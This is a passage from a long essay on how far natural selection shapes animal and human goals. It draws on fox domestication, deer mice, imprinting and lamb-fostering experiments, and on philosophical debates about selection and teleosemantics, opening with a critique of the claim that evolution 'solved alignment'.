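Others accept fitness as a standard and claim that humans meet it very well. Jacob Cannell argues this in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). "Alignment" is a term from AI research for making a system's goals match those of its makers. Cannell measures success by roughly how many copies of human genes exist, and puts humans more than four orders of magnitude above a typical great ape. That is about right, since there are over eight billion humans and probably fewer than 300,000 chimpanzees. He adds that if intelligence tended to turn animals away from reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that had died out, and nobody has found any.

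Tooby had made a more cautious version of the point decades earlier. Symons reports his remark that people cannot have behaved too badly for their fitness since the invention of farming, because the population has grown so much. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks that every new environment makes human behaviour bad for fitness. But it doesn't show what people were aiming at, and Tooby made the remark while denying that they aim at fitness.

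Population size, however, does not measure what selection favours. Selection within a species depends on *relative* fitness, and a commenter on Cannell's essay showed with an example how far relative fitness and population size can diverge. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that each animal leaves one surviving offspring on average. A new gene gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, but it also pollutes the surroundings, which reduces everyone's offspring in proportion to how common the gene is, by half once every animal has it. Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to the whole population. By then each animal leaves 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 offspring, so the population nearly halves every generation and the species may die out.

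Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species, and that it has produced many defences against genes that spread at the expense of the whole organism. Such defences exist, but species split and die out far more slowly than individuals breed and die, so selection between species has had far fewer chances to shape an animal's goals. We also can't infer much from a population's size about which genes selection favoured within it. When farming and medicine increased human numbers, they multiplied nearly all human genes, including any that made their carriers want fewer children. Chickens outnumber humans by more than two to one because people breed them for food, so their numbers are not evidence that they have goals especially suited to spreading their genes.

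The missing ruins are also weak evidence that intelligent species rarely stop reproducing, because species that could leave ruins may hardly ever have evolved. We have only one example, and as Cannell acknowledges, it is subject to an observation selection effect.

Past reproductive success also may not last. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then decline slowly. Cannell thinks that if other motives for having children failed too often, people who consciously want descendants would become more common. The Amish in North America, for example, are already growing in this way. Amish families often have six or seven children, and the population doubles about every twenty years. But children learn how large a family should be as well as inheriting genes, and some leave the community they grew up in. If wanting many children depends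 mostly on upbringing, a change in culture could end the growth before selection had much effect on the group's genes.

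## Which goals are inherited and which are learned

An Amish woman who wants seven children may have inherited the desire, learned it from her community, or both. Inheriting a goal can also mean several things. An animal may inherit a specific goal, such as getting salt. It may inherit only a reward system and have to learn from experience what is worth pursuing. Or it may inherit a way of learning, such as a tendency to prefer mates that resemble whoever raised it, so that its upbringing determines the goal.

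To distinguish these possibilities, researchers raise animals without the relevant experience, give them to foster parents, or breed from animals that behave differently. An inherited specific goal should appear without practice and persist when foster parents raise the animal. An animal that inherits only a reward system should have no interest in a good food until it has tasted it. If animals inherit a way of learning, those with similar genes but different upbringings should develop different goals, and the differences should follow a regular pattern.

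### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. He suspected that the floppy ears and patchy coats of many domestic animals are side effects of selection for tame behaviour, but his experiment also tested whether selection can change what an animal seeks. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut 1999) reports that Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke it, and watched whether it chose to approach people or other pups. Only the tamest foxes bred, which in later years meant about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females. Nobody trained the foxes, and most had only brief contact with people.

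In the first few generations, the calmest foxes merely tolerated people. In the sixth generation, a few pups began to whimper for attention and to sniff and lick the experimenters before they were a month old. These "elite" pups made up 2 per cent of that generation, 18 per cent of the tenth and 35 per cent of the twentieth. They snarled at one another as they competed for a person's attention, so they seem to have acquired a desire for it as well as lost their fear of people.

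The pups could have learned their tameness from their mothers. In *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, Trut ruled this out by moving embryos between tame females and females from a line bred for aggression. Coat colour showed which pups in a litter were transplants. One aggressive mother growled at her tame foster pups and threw them back into the nest when they rushed to greet people, while her own pups growled at people as she did.

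The foxes that Belyaev bred for tameness came from fur farms, although the popular story is that ten generations turned wild foxes into pets. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the founders to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the late nineteenth century and many foxes were already unusually friendly. Genetic evidence supports this origin. Rando, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Missing history of a modern domesticate*, found only North American types of mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to young, in 369 farmed foxes from ten populations. Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev concentrated differences the foxes already had. They also point out that chance can greatly alter which genes are common in such small populations, which makes it harder to attribute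 floppy ears to selection for tameness.

A standard formula shows how quickly selection can work on existing differences:

R = h²S

Here S is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and R is the change in the next generation's average. Trut reports that about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive response to an experimenter was genetic. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females together average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The average would then rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. The real pace was probably slower, because selection reduces variation and may have been milder at first. But even at half that pace and with no new mutations, the average fox of the sixth generation would be tamer than about 96 per cent of the founders.

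The criticism therefore weakens the experiment much more as a re-enactment of domestication than as evidence about goals. Selection changed what the foxes seek, whether the differences it acted on arose in Siberia or in Canada. Lord and colleagues accept that there are genetic differences in how the selected foxes develop socially.

It is less clear what the tame foxes inherited. Ordinary farm foxes begin to fear unfamiliar things at about six weeks, and tame ones at nine weeks or later, so tame pups have longer to get used to people. This longer period for learning may be part of what they inherited, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because elite pups seek people out before either kind of fox has become fearful. Selection may have extended every pup's interest in its mother and littermates to include humans. Dogs similarly spend more time close to people than wolves do. In *The Effect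 of Domestication and Experience on the Social Interaction*, dogs spent about 92 per cent of a session in contact with a familiar person, compared with 58 per cent for wolves raised by people in a similar way.

Breeding for tameness also leaves many of an animal's goals unchanged. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes an experiment on red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens. Birds bred for less fear of humans became calmer and explored less, but remained just as motivated to perch and dust-bathe.

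### Burrows and parental care in deer mice

Some of the best evidence on behavioural differences that arose in nature, rather than through selective breeding like Belyaev's, comes from two closely related species of American mice. *Behavioral genetics and genomics* (Hoekstra and Robinson, 2022) reviews this evidence. In the laboratory, oldfield mice dig burrows about 40 centimetres long, with an escape tunnel that rises almost to the surface. Deer mice dig a short entrance tunnel and no escape tunnel. Oldfield mice dig their species' burrow even if they have never touched soil before or have grown up with deer mouse foster parents, and they start at 19 days old, before they are weaned.

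The two species can interbreed, so researchers could study how the difference is inherited. First-generation hybrids dig like oldfield mice. When these hybrids mate with deer mice, their young dig burrows of every length in between, and some dig a long burrow without an exit or a short one with one. Three regions of the genome, on different chromosomes, together account for about 15 per cent of the variation in length. A region on a fourth chromosome affects whether the mouse digs an exit.

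Separate inherited tendencies, such as to keep digging and to turn upwards, would explain the mixed burrows more easily than an inherited mental plan of a safe home. Hoekstra and Robinson doubt that there is any gene "for burrowing", and suggest that the relevant genes might affect muscles, the order of movements or the motivation to dig. The emergency exit has an obvious as-if goal, escape from a snake, but nobody has shown that the mouse represents this goal while digging.

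Parental care looks more like a goal, since a parent has to find a stray pup and bring it back. Oldfield mice build better nests than deer mice, huddle with their pups more and retrieve them more often. Here too, fostered pups grew up to behave like their biological parents, according to Scientific American. In *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017) crossed the species twice and found 12 regions of the genome that affect care, eight of them with different effects in males and females. One region linked to nest building contains the gene for the hormone vasopressin. *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice* reports that this gene is about three times as active in deer mice, which build the poorer nests. Because some regions affect the sexes differently, selection could make fathers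 more attentive without changing mothers, and there may be no single inherited goal of looking after the young.

A difference between wild populations can also be entirely due to circumstances. Deer mice on some islands differ greatly in aggression from mainland deer mice, but when researchers raised the offspring of both in the same laboratory, the difference disappeared.

### What a chick knows about its mother

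A newly hatched chick must quickly find its mother and stay near her. It learns who she is by *filial imprinting*, in which a young animal's social behaviour becomes restricted to a particular individual or object. Goslings that hatched in Konrad Lorenz's incubator imprinted on him, or more precisely on his boots (*Attraction to Motion*, 2005).

Chicks hatch with some preferences about what to approach. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched chicks in darkness and showed them moving points of light. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like the joints of a walking hen over points that moved as no animal does. But they were just as attracted to points that moved like a walking cat. According to *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, inexperienced chicks also approach stuffed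 heads, including that of a polecat, which preys on chicks.

Other experiments have found more untrained preferences. *A spontaneous gravity prior* (Bliss, Vasas and colleagues, 2023) reports that chicks prefer things that move upwards, which lifeless objects rarely do for long. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion* (Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues, 2024), chicks saw two hens outlined in light. Females preferred the hens to face each other, while males showed no preference. Researchers have not found every plausible preference they looked for. *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects* reports one negative result.

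A chick seems to inherit the ability to recognize a few simple signs of an animal, rather than a description of a hen. These signs are usually enough because the first animal a chick sees is nearly always its mother. Selection explains why the chick follows animals rather than stones, but it learns which animal to follow from experience. This learning is possible only for a brief period, so a gosling that has imprinted on a pair of boots has little chance to correct the mistake.

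### Lambs raised by goats

Early experience can also determine what an animal wants as an adult. In *sexual imprinting*, young animals learn what a mate should be like from those who raise them. *Mothers determine sexual preferences* (Kendrick, Hinton and colleagues, 1998) describes a test of this in which newborn lambs and kids were exchanged. Goats raised 21 lambs and sheep raised 18 kids, according to Discover's *Maa-Maa's Boys* (1998). All of them lived in mixed groups, where they could also get to know their own species.

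*Sex differences in the influence of mothers on the sociosexual preferences* (2001) reports that fostered males grew up to prefer females of their foster mother's species, both as company and as mates. Three years of living only with their own species hardly changed this preference. Fostered females at first had a similar but weaker preference. After one or two years with their own species, they would mate only with its males, though they kept some interest in the company of their foster mother's species.

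Because the males had been around both species from the start, familiarity alone cannot explain their choice, and the bond with the mother probably matters most. The preference can form without hormones from the adult testes, since males castrated within two days of birth showed the same mating preference when they received testosterone later. The paper suggests that hormones acting on the brain before or just after birth make males less able to revise what they have learned.

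This is strong evidence that the animals learned which mates to prefer. Animals with much the same genes pursued different mates after different upbringings, and the males, including rams raised by goats, kept their preference long after the foster mother had gone. But nobody taught them to want a mate. Fostering also changed which species they resembled in play and grooming, but not in climbing, browsing, aggression or calls, which stayed typical of their own species.

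Mice use the same kind of experience differently. In *Developmental Social Environment Imprints Female Preference for Male Song in Mice*, researchers exchanged young between two strains of laboratory mice. Fostered females came to prefer the song of males from their own strain, while their sisters who were not fostered preferred the song of the other strain. Females that grew up without a father had no preference. Female mice thus seem to be attracted to males unlike the one who raised them, which would help them avoid inbreeding, whereas fostered lambs are attracted to animals like their foster mother. Both species learn from a parent, but they probably inherited their opposite ways of using what they learn, since it is hard to see where they could have learned them.

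### Food, salt and sugar

Even wanting food when hungry seems to be partly learned. The lever experiments showed that hunger doesn't make a rat work harder for a new food until the rat has eaten that food while hungry. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*, which means learning by experience how good something is in a particular bodily state. Bernard Balleine reported in 1992 that rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full, unless they had previously eaten the food on a full stomach. Rats apparently inherit a reward system that makes eating more pleasant when they are hungry, but must learn this for each food.

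Rats' appetite for salt is among the clearest cases of an inherited specific goal. In 1968 Edward Krieckhaus and George Wolf let thirsty rats press a lever for water, which was salty for some rats and plain for others. They then made the rats short of sodium for the first time in their lives and disconnected the lever. The rats that had earned salty water pressed the lever more than the others did. They had learned where to get salt, but they had not needed to learn that salt is good when the body lacks it.

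Differences between species show that the reward system varies with ancestry. Cats are indifferent to sugar, and in 2005 Xia Li, Joseph Brand and colleagues found that one of the two genes a cat needs for a sweetness receptor is broken. Because a cat cannot detect sweetness, experience cannot teach it to work for a sweet taste. Hummingbirds also come from ancestors that had lost this gene, but they live on nectar. In 2014 Maude Baldwin and colleagues showed that hummingbirds' receptor for savoury tastes has changed so that it also detects sugar. We would expect this if selection shapes rewards to fit an animal's way of life.

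Some rewards that look basic may depend on upbringing. *Fantastic beasts and how to study them* notes that, during a limited period of their youth, mice have to learn to find social contact rewarding.

### Selection by consequences

The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought that learning and evolution work on the same principle, which in 1981 he called *selection by consequences*. He described it at three levels. The first is natural selection. The second is learning during an animal's life, in which reward makes the actions that led to it more frequent. The third is human culture, in which practices such as a better way of making tools last because they help the group that uses them. Skinner thought this principle made purposes unnecessary as explanations. In his view, a rat presses a lever because pressing has brought sugar before, not in order to get sugar.

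The comparison suits habits well. An over-trained rat that keeps pressing for pellets it now dislikes behaves much like a species whose environment has changed too fast for selection to catch up. But the rats that stopped pressing straight away are a serious problem for Skinner, because they stopped even though every press they had made had been followed by something good. Natural selection has no counterpart to this, because a trait cannot become rarer until it does worse.

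Rats can also learn without reward. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze with no food in it for ten days. On the eleventh day they put food at the end, and the rats needed only one more day to make as few mistakes as rats that had found food there all along. They had evidently been learning the layout during the first ten days.

A defender of Skinner could say that the selection happens inside the head. Campbell allowed for this, and Daniel Dennett argued similarly in the 1970s that animals can try out actions in an inner environment and drop the bad ones before performing them. Planning may well work this way. But an imagined action has no real consequences, so the animal must choose by how much it values the imagined outcome, which reintroduces the represented goal that Skinner hoped to do without.

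Skinner's principle also leaves open which consequences affect which behaviour. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water, with a light and a click that went off whenever they drank. Rats that then became ill learned to avoid the flavour but not the light and click, while rats that received electric shocks did the opposite. If rats treated all cues alike, they would have learned equally about both. Since illness usually comes from food and sudden pain usually does not, rats seem to inherit a way of learning that suits their world.

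### Ways of thinking that come from culture

Humans may have to learn some of the abilities they use to acquire goals. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds are products of culture, and that children acquire them from other people, much as they acquire reading, rather than inheriting them in their genes. Reading shows that a specialised mechanism in the brain need not be inherited. Skilled readers have a patch of cortex that responds specially to written words, though writing is only about five thousand years old and most people's ancestors could not read until a few generations ago.

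Heyes thinks humans inherit something less dramatic through their genes. They are more tolerant of one another than other apes are, attend to faces and voices from birth, and have more powerful general abilities to learn and control themselves. The tame foxes make part of this easier to believe, since a change in fear and sociability can greatly alter what a young animal has the chance to learn.

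Much of the argument depends on what newborn babies can do. For decades, psychologists believed that babies imitate gestures such as sticking out the tongue within days of birth. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies on eleven gestures at four ages between one and nine weeks, and found no imitation of any of them. Andrew Meltzoff, who had first reported the effect, replied that the study's method was flawed and that its data showed babies copying the tongue gesture. Language is harder for Heyes to explain. When deaf children in Nicaragua first came together in schools in the late 1970s, they had no shared sign language to learn. Over the following years, they and the younger children who joined them created one with its own grammar. The language developed through culture, but it must also have depended a good deal on abilities the children already had.

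Heyes's theory is about mechanisms of thought, not directly about goals. But if she is even partly right, selection shapes human goals less directly than it shapes a ram's, because people would learn many of their goals through imitation and conversation, and would first have learned how to imitate and converse from other people.

### Games and vows

People also adopt goals that bring them no evident benefit. The philosopher Bernard Suits wrote in 1978 that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers want the ball in the hole but would not be satisfied with carrying it there. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has pointed out that players can care intensely about such a goal for an afternoon and then drop it. Children start adopting such goals early. In a 2008 study, Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues taught three-year-olds a simple invented game, and many of the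 children protested when a puppet played it wrongly. Monks and nuns who take a vow of celibacy adopt a lifelong goal that conflicts with one of the strongest inherited desires.

These goals might all be means to inherited rewards. A golfer may enjoy exercise, company and winning, and a monk may gain respect or hope for salvation. This is surely part of the explanation, but the goals are still arbitrary, because an inherited desire for respect leads one person to golf, another to chess and a third to a monastery, depending on what the people around them respect. Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that a motive can also outlast its original cause. For example, a sailor who first went to sea only to earn a living may long for it after he retires. If Allport was right, we can't assume that every adult goal still depends on an inherited reward.

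The ability to take on almost any goal may itself be an adaptation. Herbert Simon made an argument of this kind in 1990. People who readily accept what others teach them gain a great deal, because they could never work out so much for themselves. But they can't check every lesson, so they sometimes accept one that lowers their fitness. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that one in fifty of these people takes a vow of celibacy and has no children, while the rest have 10 per cent more children than other people. On average, they still have 1.1 × 0.98 ≈ 1.08 times as many children, so their readiness to learn from others spreads, even though some of them are celibate in every generation.

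A 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten gives this some support. They showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box, and included some useless steps. When the box was transparent, so that the useless steps were obvious, the chimpanzees mostly left them out, while the children kept copying them. People do seem unusually willing to adopt others' aims without seeing the point. On Heyes's view, however, this willingness could itself come from how adults treat children.

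Celibacy may also reduce fitness less than it appears to. In 2022 Alberto Micheletti, Ruth Mace and colleagues reported on villages on the eastern Tibetan Plateau, where families often sent a young son to a monastery. Men with a monk brother had more children than other men, perhaps because they faced less competition for the family's property, and parents of monks had more grandchildren. But parents usually made the decision, so these benefits may help explain why they wanted a monk in the family, and much less about why a grown man keeps his vow.

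Another explanation is that the ability to adopt arbitrary goals is a by-product of other abilities and gave our ancestors no advantage of its own. People can imagine results that don't yet exist, attach value to them and resist distractions, and each of these abilities helps with finding food or raising children. Together they also make golf possible, just as eyes and language make reading possible. This seems the better explanation of games, because it requires no further adaptation. Simon's explanation is stronger for goals that people take from their community. To decide between the two, researchers would need to know whether people differ genetically in how readily they adopt goals and whether those differences affected how many children our ancestors had, and nobody has good evidence on either question.

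### How much ancestry decides

Estimates of what percentage of a goal is inherited can mislead. On an ordinary farm, ewes raise all the lambs and nearly every ram prefers ewes, so the preference looks inborn. Researchers learned how much it depends on the mother only by exchanging lambs and kids. Similarly, the 35 per cent figure for foxes describes differences among animals that lived in much the same conditions, and it might be quite different if some of them had grown up in people's homes.

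It is more useful to ask how far ancestry narrows the range of goals an animal could come to pursue. Salt is the same substance in every generation and the body can detect it, so rats can inherit the goal of getting it. Each generation of chicks has a different mother, so chicks inherit only a few cues and a way of learning the rest. Most ancestors never encountered levers, golf clubs or pensions, so animals and people have to learn about them entirely from experience. The economists' models of reward predict roughly this pattern, in which animals inherit the lasting facts and learn the local ones.

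For most animals, selection explains the general kinds of things they pursue, such as food, safety, company and mates, and often how easily they can change their minds. Learning explains which particular food, companion or mate they pursue and how they try to get it. The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a similar line, arguing that an animal's own reasons for acting come from learning, not selection.

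The division between inherited and learned goals is least certain for social goals. Researchers could learn more about the foxes by raising tame pups without human contact until after the age when fear normally begins, then seeing whether the pups still seek people out. No such experiment is possible with humans, who all grow up in some culture. If imitation and language are largely inherited, selection has equipped people quite specifically to adopt the goals of those around them. If Heyes is right, selection has given people a sociable temperament and a great capacity to learn, but has otherwise had little influence on what they want.

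## Philosophical arguments over whether selection explains an animal's goals

Philosophers could disagree about whether selection explains a laboratory rat's goal of eating sugar even if biologists knew everything about how the rat came to like it, including which genes build its sweetness receptors and how much better its sugar-liking ancestors fed than their rivals. Some hold that selection explains facts about rats in general but nothing about this particular rat. Others deny that there is any fact about which trait selection favoured. Some think that selection determines what the rat's goal is, while others think that living things must have goals before selection can act on them.

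### Why this rat likes sugar

In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober imagined a school that admits children to a room only if they can read. The admission test explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why Sam, one of the children, can. Sam can read because his parents and teachers taught him. Sober thought that natural selection similarly explains why most rats like sugar, but not why a particular rat does. Philosophers call this the *negative view*.

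The two cases differ because Sam existed before the test, while the rat exists only because its ancestors survived. If liking sugar helped them survive, selection for liking sugar seems to be part of the reason why the rat is here, liking sugar. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, rejects Sober's conclusion but shows that this argument is not enough. By the same reasoning, Birch could explain why he has an opposable thumb by pointing out that his ancestors benefited from having an appendix. Their appendixes may help explain why he exists, but not why he has that kind of thumb. In Sober's own example, his sweet tooth explains why he ordered a dessert, but not why he is looking at cake rather than ice cream. An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another is *contrastive*, and it has to include something that made the difference between them.

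Applied to the rat, Sober's argument is as follows. The philosopher Joel Pust pointed out that it needs the premise about parents.

1. Selection explains why this rat likes sugar rather than being indifferent to it only if this same rat would have been indifferent had selection favoured indifference.
2. This rat could not have had different parents.
3. If selection had favoured indifference, the rat's parents would either have had no young or have had young with the same traits as their actual young.
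4. So if selection had favoured indifference, this rat would either not have existed or have liked sugar anyway.
5. So selection does not explain why this rat likes sugar rather than being indifferent to it.

The third premise fits what we know about mutation. Selection can stop two rats from breeding, but it doesn't change the genes in their eggs and sperm.

Karen Neander replied that selection is cumulative, so it does more than remove candidates. Suppose that liking sugar requires two mutations, one for a sweetness receptor and one that connects the receptor to the reward system, and that the receptor is slightly useful by itself. A million rats are born in each generation, and the connecting mutation occurs in one birth in ten million. If only one rat in each generation has the receptor, a rat with both mutations will be born about once in ten million generations. If selection has spread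 the receptor to every rat, one will be born about once in ten generations. So selection helps explain why there are any sugar-liking rats.

In *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, Helgeson (2015) agrees with Neander that selection is more than a sieve, but thinks Sober's argument doesn't depend on the point. If the receptor had never spread, a taste for sugar might never have evolved, but then this rat would not have existed at all, rather than existing without the taste.

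Mohan Matthen instead questioned the premise about parents. Suppose the rat's mother mated with a sugar-liking male because the males indifferent to sugar had starved. Under different selection, she would have mated with an indifferent male and might have had an indifferent pup. Sober has to say that this pup would have been a different rat, which relies on *origin essentialism*, the doctrine that an organism could not have had any parents but its own. Saul Kripke defended the doctrine by arguing that a girl born to Mr and Mrs Truman might have grown up to be just like Elizabeth II but would not have been her. Matthen asked why a biologist should accept any such doctrine.

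Helgeson answers that Matthen needs a doctrine too, because anyone who claims that this same rat would have been indifferent must say what makes it the same rat. Usually this is easy: when a runner says he would have finished a half-marathon with more training, he means a person who shares his life up to the point where the training changed. But if the change in selection came before the rat was conceived, the actual rat and the imagined one share no stretch of life. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, adds that Matthen would have to show that the change in selection would cause this rat to have other parents. These are good replies, but they defend Sober's premise only by showing that its critics have no better alternative.

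Birch accepts the premise about parents but rejects the first premise, which tests an explanation by asking what would have happened without it. Suppose a traveller can't get from London to Paris because there are leaves on the line in London and the drivers in Paris are on strike. Clearing the leaves alone would not have got him there, and neither would ending the strike alone, so by Sober's test neither explains why he is stuck. The same problem arises in biology if rats without a taste for sugar always die before breeding. If a rat's parents had carried genes for indifference to sugar, they would have died before breeding, and the rat would never have been born to be indifferent. The test then implies that the parents' genes don't explain their offspring's taste, which is absurd.

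Birch prefers a method from the philosopher Michael Strevens. We imagine the most plausible way the alternative could have happened, and see what would have had to be different. For the traveller to reach Paris, both the leaves and the strike would have to be absent, so both help explain why he didn't. For an insect that looks like a stick to have looked like a leaf, its ancestors would have had to pass through forms that looked like neither, which selection would have removed. Selection would have had to be different, so it helps explain why this insect looks like a stick.

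Whether selection explains a rat's taste for sugar depends on the alternative we compare it with. A single new mutation could make a rat indifferent to sugar by breaking a receptor gene, like the one that is broken in cats. That could happen without any change in past selection, so even Birch's method may not show that selection explains why this rat likes sugar rather than being indifferent. The method works better for explaining why the rat has the tastes of a rat rather than those of a vampire bat, since many of the intermediate animals would have starved.

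Witteveen objects that the question about the rat presupposes that the rat exists, so we should compare only situations in which it does. In those situations, different parental genes would have given the rat a different taste, so the test doesn't have the absurd result. Selection still makes no difference, because it affects only whether there is such a rat. Witteveen makes the same objection to Bence Nanay, who argued that where food is scarce, a mother with a useful trait may survive only because her brother without it died. The brother's death may explain why she lived to have young, but not why any one of them, given that it exists, has the trait.

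Selection does affect what an existing animal wants in one kind of case. Tim Lewens described traits that develop only if enough other members of the species have certain traits. Young rats, for example, learn which foods to prefer partly from the smell of food on other rats' breath. If selection removes the adults that eat one food, a pup already in the nest may grow up to prefer another. The pup and its parents are the same either way, so no puzzle about identity arises. Brian McLoone concluded in 2013 that such cases refute the usual version of the negative view. Witteveen replies that they are explanations by development in which selection plays a part. That reply may save Sober's thesis, but selection still affects the pup, and this effect matters for any animal that learns its goals from others.

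Apart from such cases, the negative view is probably right about the question Sober asked, but that question is narrow. Birch worries that if the view is correct, nothing explains why a newly hatched chameleon is so well equipped to catch insects. It seems enough to answer that the chameleon resembles its parents, and that selection explains why the chameleons available to be parents were good at catching insects. Similarly, someone who asks why a rat likes sugar usually wants to know why rats in general do, and Sober never denied that selection can explain that.

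### Whether there is a fact about what selection favoured

*What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, denied that selection explains an animal's goals. The book accepted that all life has a common ancestry and rejected creationism, but argued that selection cannot favor one trait over another if the two always occur together. Where all sweet foods are rich in energy and all energy-rich foods are sweet, the rats that seek sweetness are also the ones that seek energy, so the two traits spread together. Fodor had earlier asked, in the London Review of Books, whether polar bears were selected for being white or for matching their surroundings.

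Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, sets out the argument in premises. With the rat's traits filled in, they are:

1. If there was selection for seeking energy but not for seeking sweetness, then energy-seeking would have spread, and sweetness-seeking would not, had the two come apart.
2. A claim of this kind about what would have happened can be true only if natural selection has a mind that can tell the traits apart, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
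3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws.
5. So it is false that there was selection for seeking energy but not for seeking sweetness.

Sober's reply depends on the distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*, which he drew in 1984 using a child's toy. The toy is a tube containing balls of several sizes and a series of sieves with smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls happen to be the green ones, so only green balls reach the bottom when the tube is shaken. There was selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size, because their size caused them to fall through and their colour did not. Similarly, hearts both pump blood and make thumping noises. If pumping caused animals to leave more young, there was selection for pumping, and the noise was a by-product.

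When two traits occur together, such as the heart's pumping and its noise, we can find out which one matters by separating them, for example by muffling the heart in some animals and stopping it from pumping in others. Geneticists do much the same when they disable one of two genes that normally occur together, then the other, then both. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept such experiments elsewhere, agreeing that someone who wonders whether whisky or ice makes him tipsy can try each without the other. But they think selection poses a special problem. Sober answers that it can't pose one, because selection for a trait simply means that having the trait causes greater reproductive success, which requires no mind, so if science can separate causes from correlations at all, it can do so here.

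As for laws, Sober points to a model that the biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Suppose a population of 60 males and 40 females produces 120 young. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so males average two young each and females average three. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise and mating is random, parents who produce only daughters can expect 50% more grandchildren than parents who produce only sons. Selection therefore favors producing daughters whenever males outnumber females.

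This generalisation supports claims about what would happen if the proportions changed, which is what the argument requires of a law. Sober thinks that it is a mathematical truth when stated carefully. If mathematical truths can be laws, then there are laws about what selection favours. If laws have to rest on observation, then the argument should not require a law, because Fisher's model supports the same claims without being a law.

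Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also argued that no such laws are possible because whether a trait helps depends so much on circumstances. Sober replies that the gravitational force on the Earth depends on the Sun, the Moon and everything else, yet there are still laws of gravity. Fodor later said that the book's thesis was only that there can be no theory of which traits selection favours. Fisher's model is a good answer to this version too, because it is part of such a theory.

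The causal reply defeats the argument, but it doesn't always single out one trait. A heart's thumping is a side effect of its pumping, but a polar bear matches the snow by being white, and rats got energy by seeking sweetness. Sober's definition of an adaptation allows for both the means and the result. A taste for sweetness is an adaptation for getting energy if it evolved because it led rats to energy. Whether it did is a definite fact about the past, which a biologist could test with a calorie-free sweetener. But that fact leaves open whether the rat's own goal is sweetness or energy.

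### Whether past selection fixes what a goal is about

According to *teleosemantics*, past selection helps settle such questions because it determines what an animal's inner states are about. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each proposed a version in 1984, and Neander later developed another. All three philosophers start from the fact that mental states can be mistaken. A nervous person may mistake a coat on a door for a burglar. If her fear were about whatever caused it, it would be about coats as well as burglars, and it could never be wrong.

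Biological functions leave room for failure in a similar way. A diseased heart that no longer pumps still has the function of pumping. On the most common account, it has this function because pumping made earlier hearts spread. If an inner state also has a function from past selection, it can fail to perform that function. An alarm whose function is to respond to danger is mistaken when it responds to a coat. On Papineau's account, a desire likewise aims at whatever result made selection favour it. If this is right, selection explains how rats came to have a goal and is also part of what makes it a goal of getting one thing rather than another.

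The standard test case is a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond strongly to small dark objects moving across its view. A frog snaps at a passing fly, but also at a lead pellet flicked past it. For Millikan, the state that makes the frog snap is about food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the dark speck was edible, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. For Neander, the state is about a small, dark, moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. On her view, the frog sees the pellet correctly, even though it can't eat it. Papineau has suggested that there may be no precise answer for an animal as simple as a frog.

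Fodor raised this problem in 1990, long before he used a similar argument against Darwin. The causal reply helps only in part, because the candidates form a chain. A speck was usually a fly, a fly was food, food gave energy, and energy led to offspring. Selection depended on every link, so the history of selection alone doesn't determine which one is the animal's goal. If we choose the first link, the rat wants only a taste, and if we choose the last, every animal wants offspring, which is hard to reconcile with how readily people use contraception.

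Experiments on living animals are more informative. Rats come to prefer flavours that have been followed by calories, whereas a rat that wanted only sweetness would have no reason to prefer sugar to an equally sweet drink without calories. Rats therefore probably value both the taste of food and something about its effects on the body. Such experiments are a sensible way to choose between the candidate goals, but they rely on the rat's present nervous system and what it has learned, and only indirectly on its ancestry.

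Donald Davidson's Swampman, a thought experiment from 1987, raises a different difficulty. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy walks to his house and seems to write philosophy. Davidson thought that it would have no thoughts, because it had never learned what any word means. Teleosemantics implies the same for a different reason. Nothing in Swampman's brain is there because of selection, so nothing in it has a function.

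A swamp rat that was an exact copy of a rat that had learned to press a lever for sugar would press the lever straight away. If sugar then made it ill, it would presumably press less, as Adams and Dickinson's rats did. So it would pass the usual test for a represented goal, although according to teleosemantics it wants nothing.

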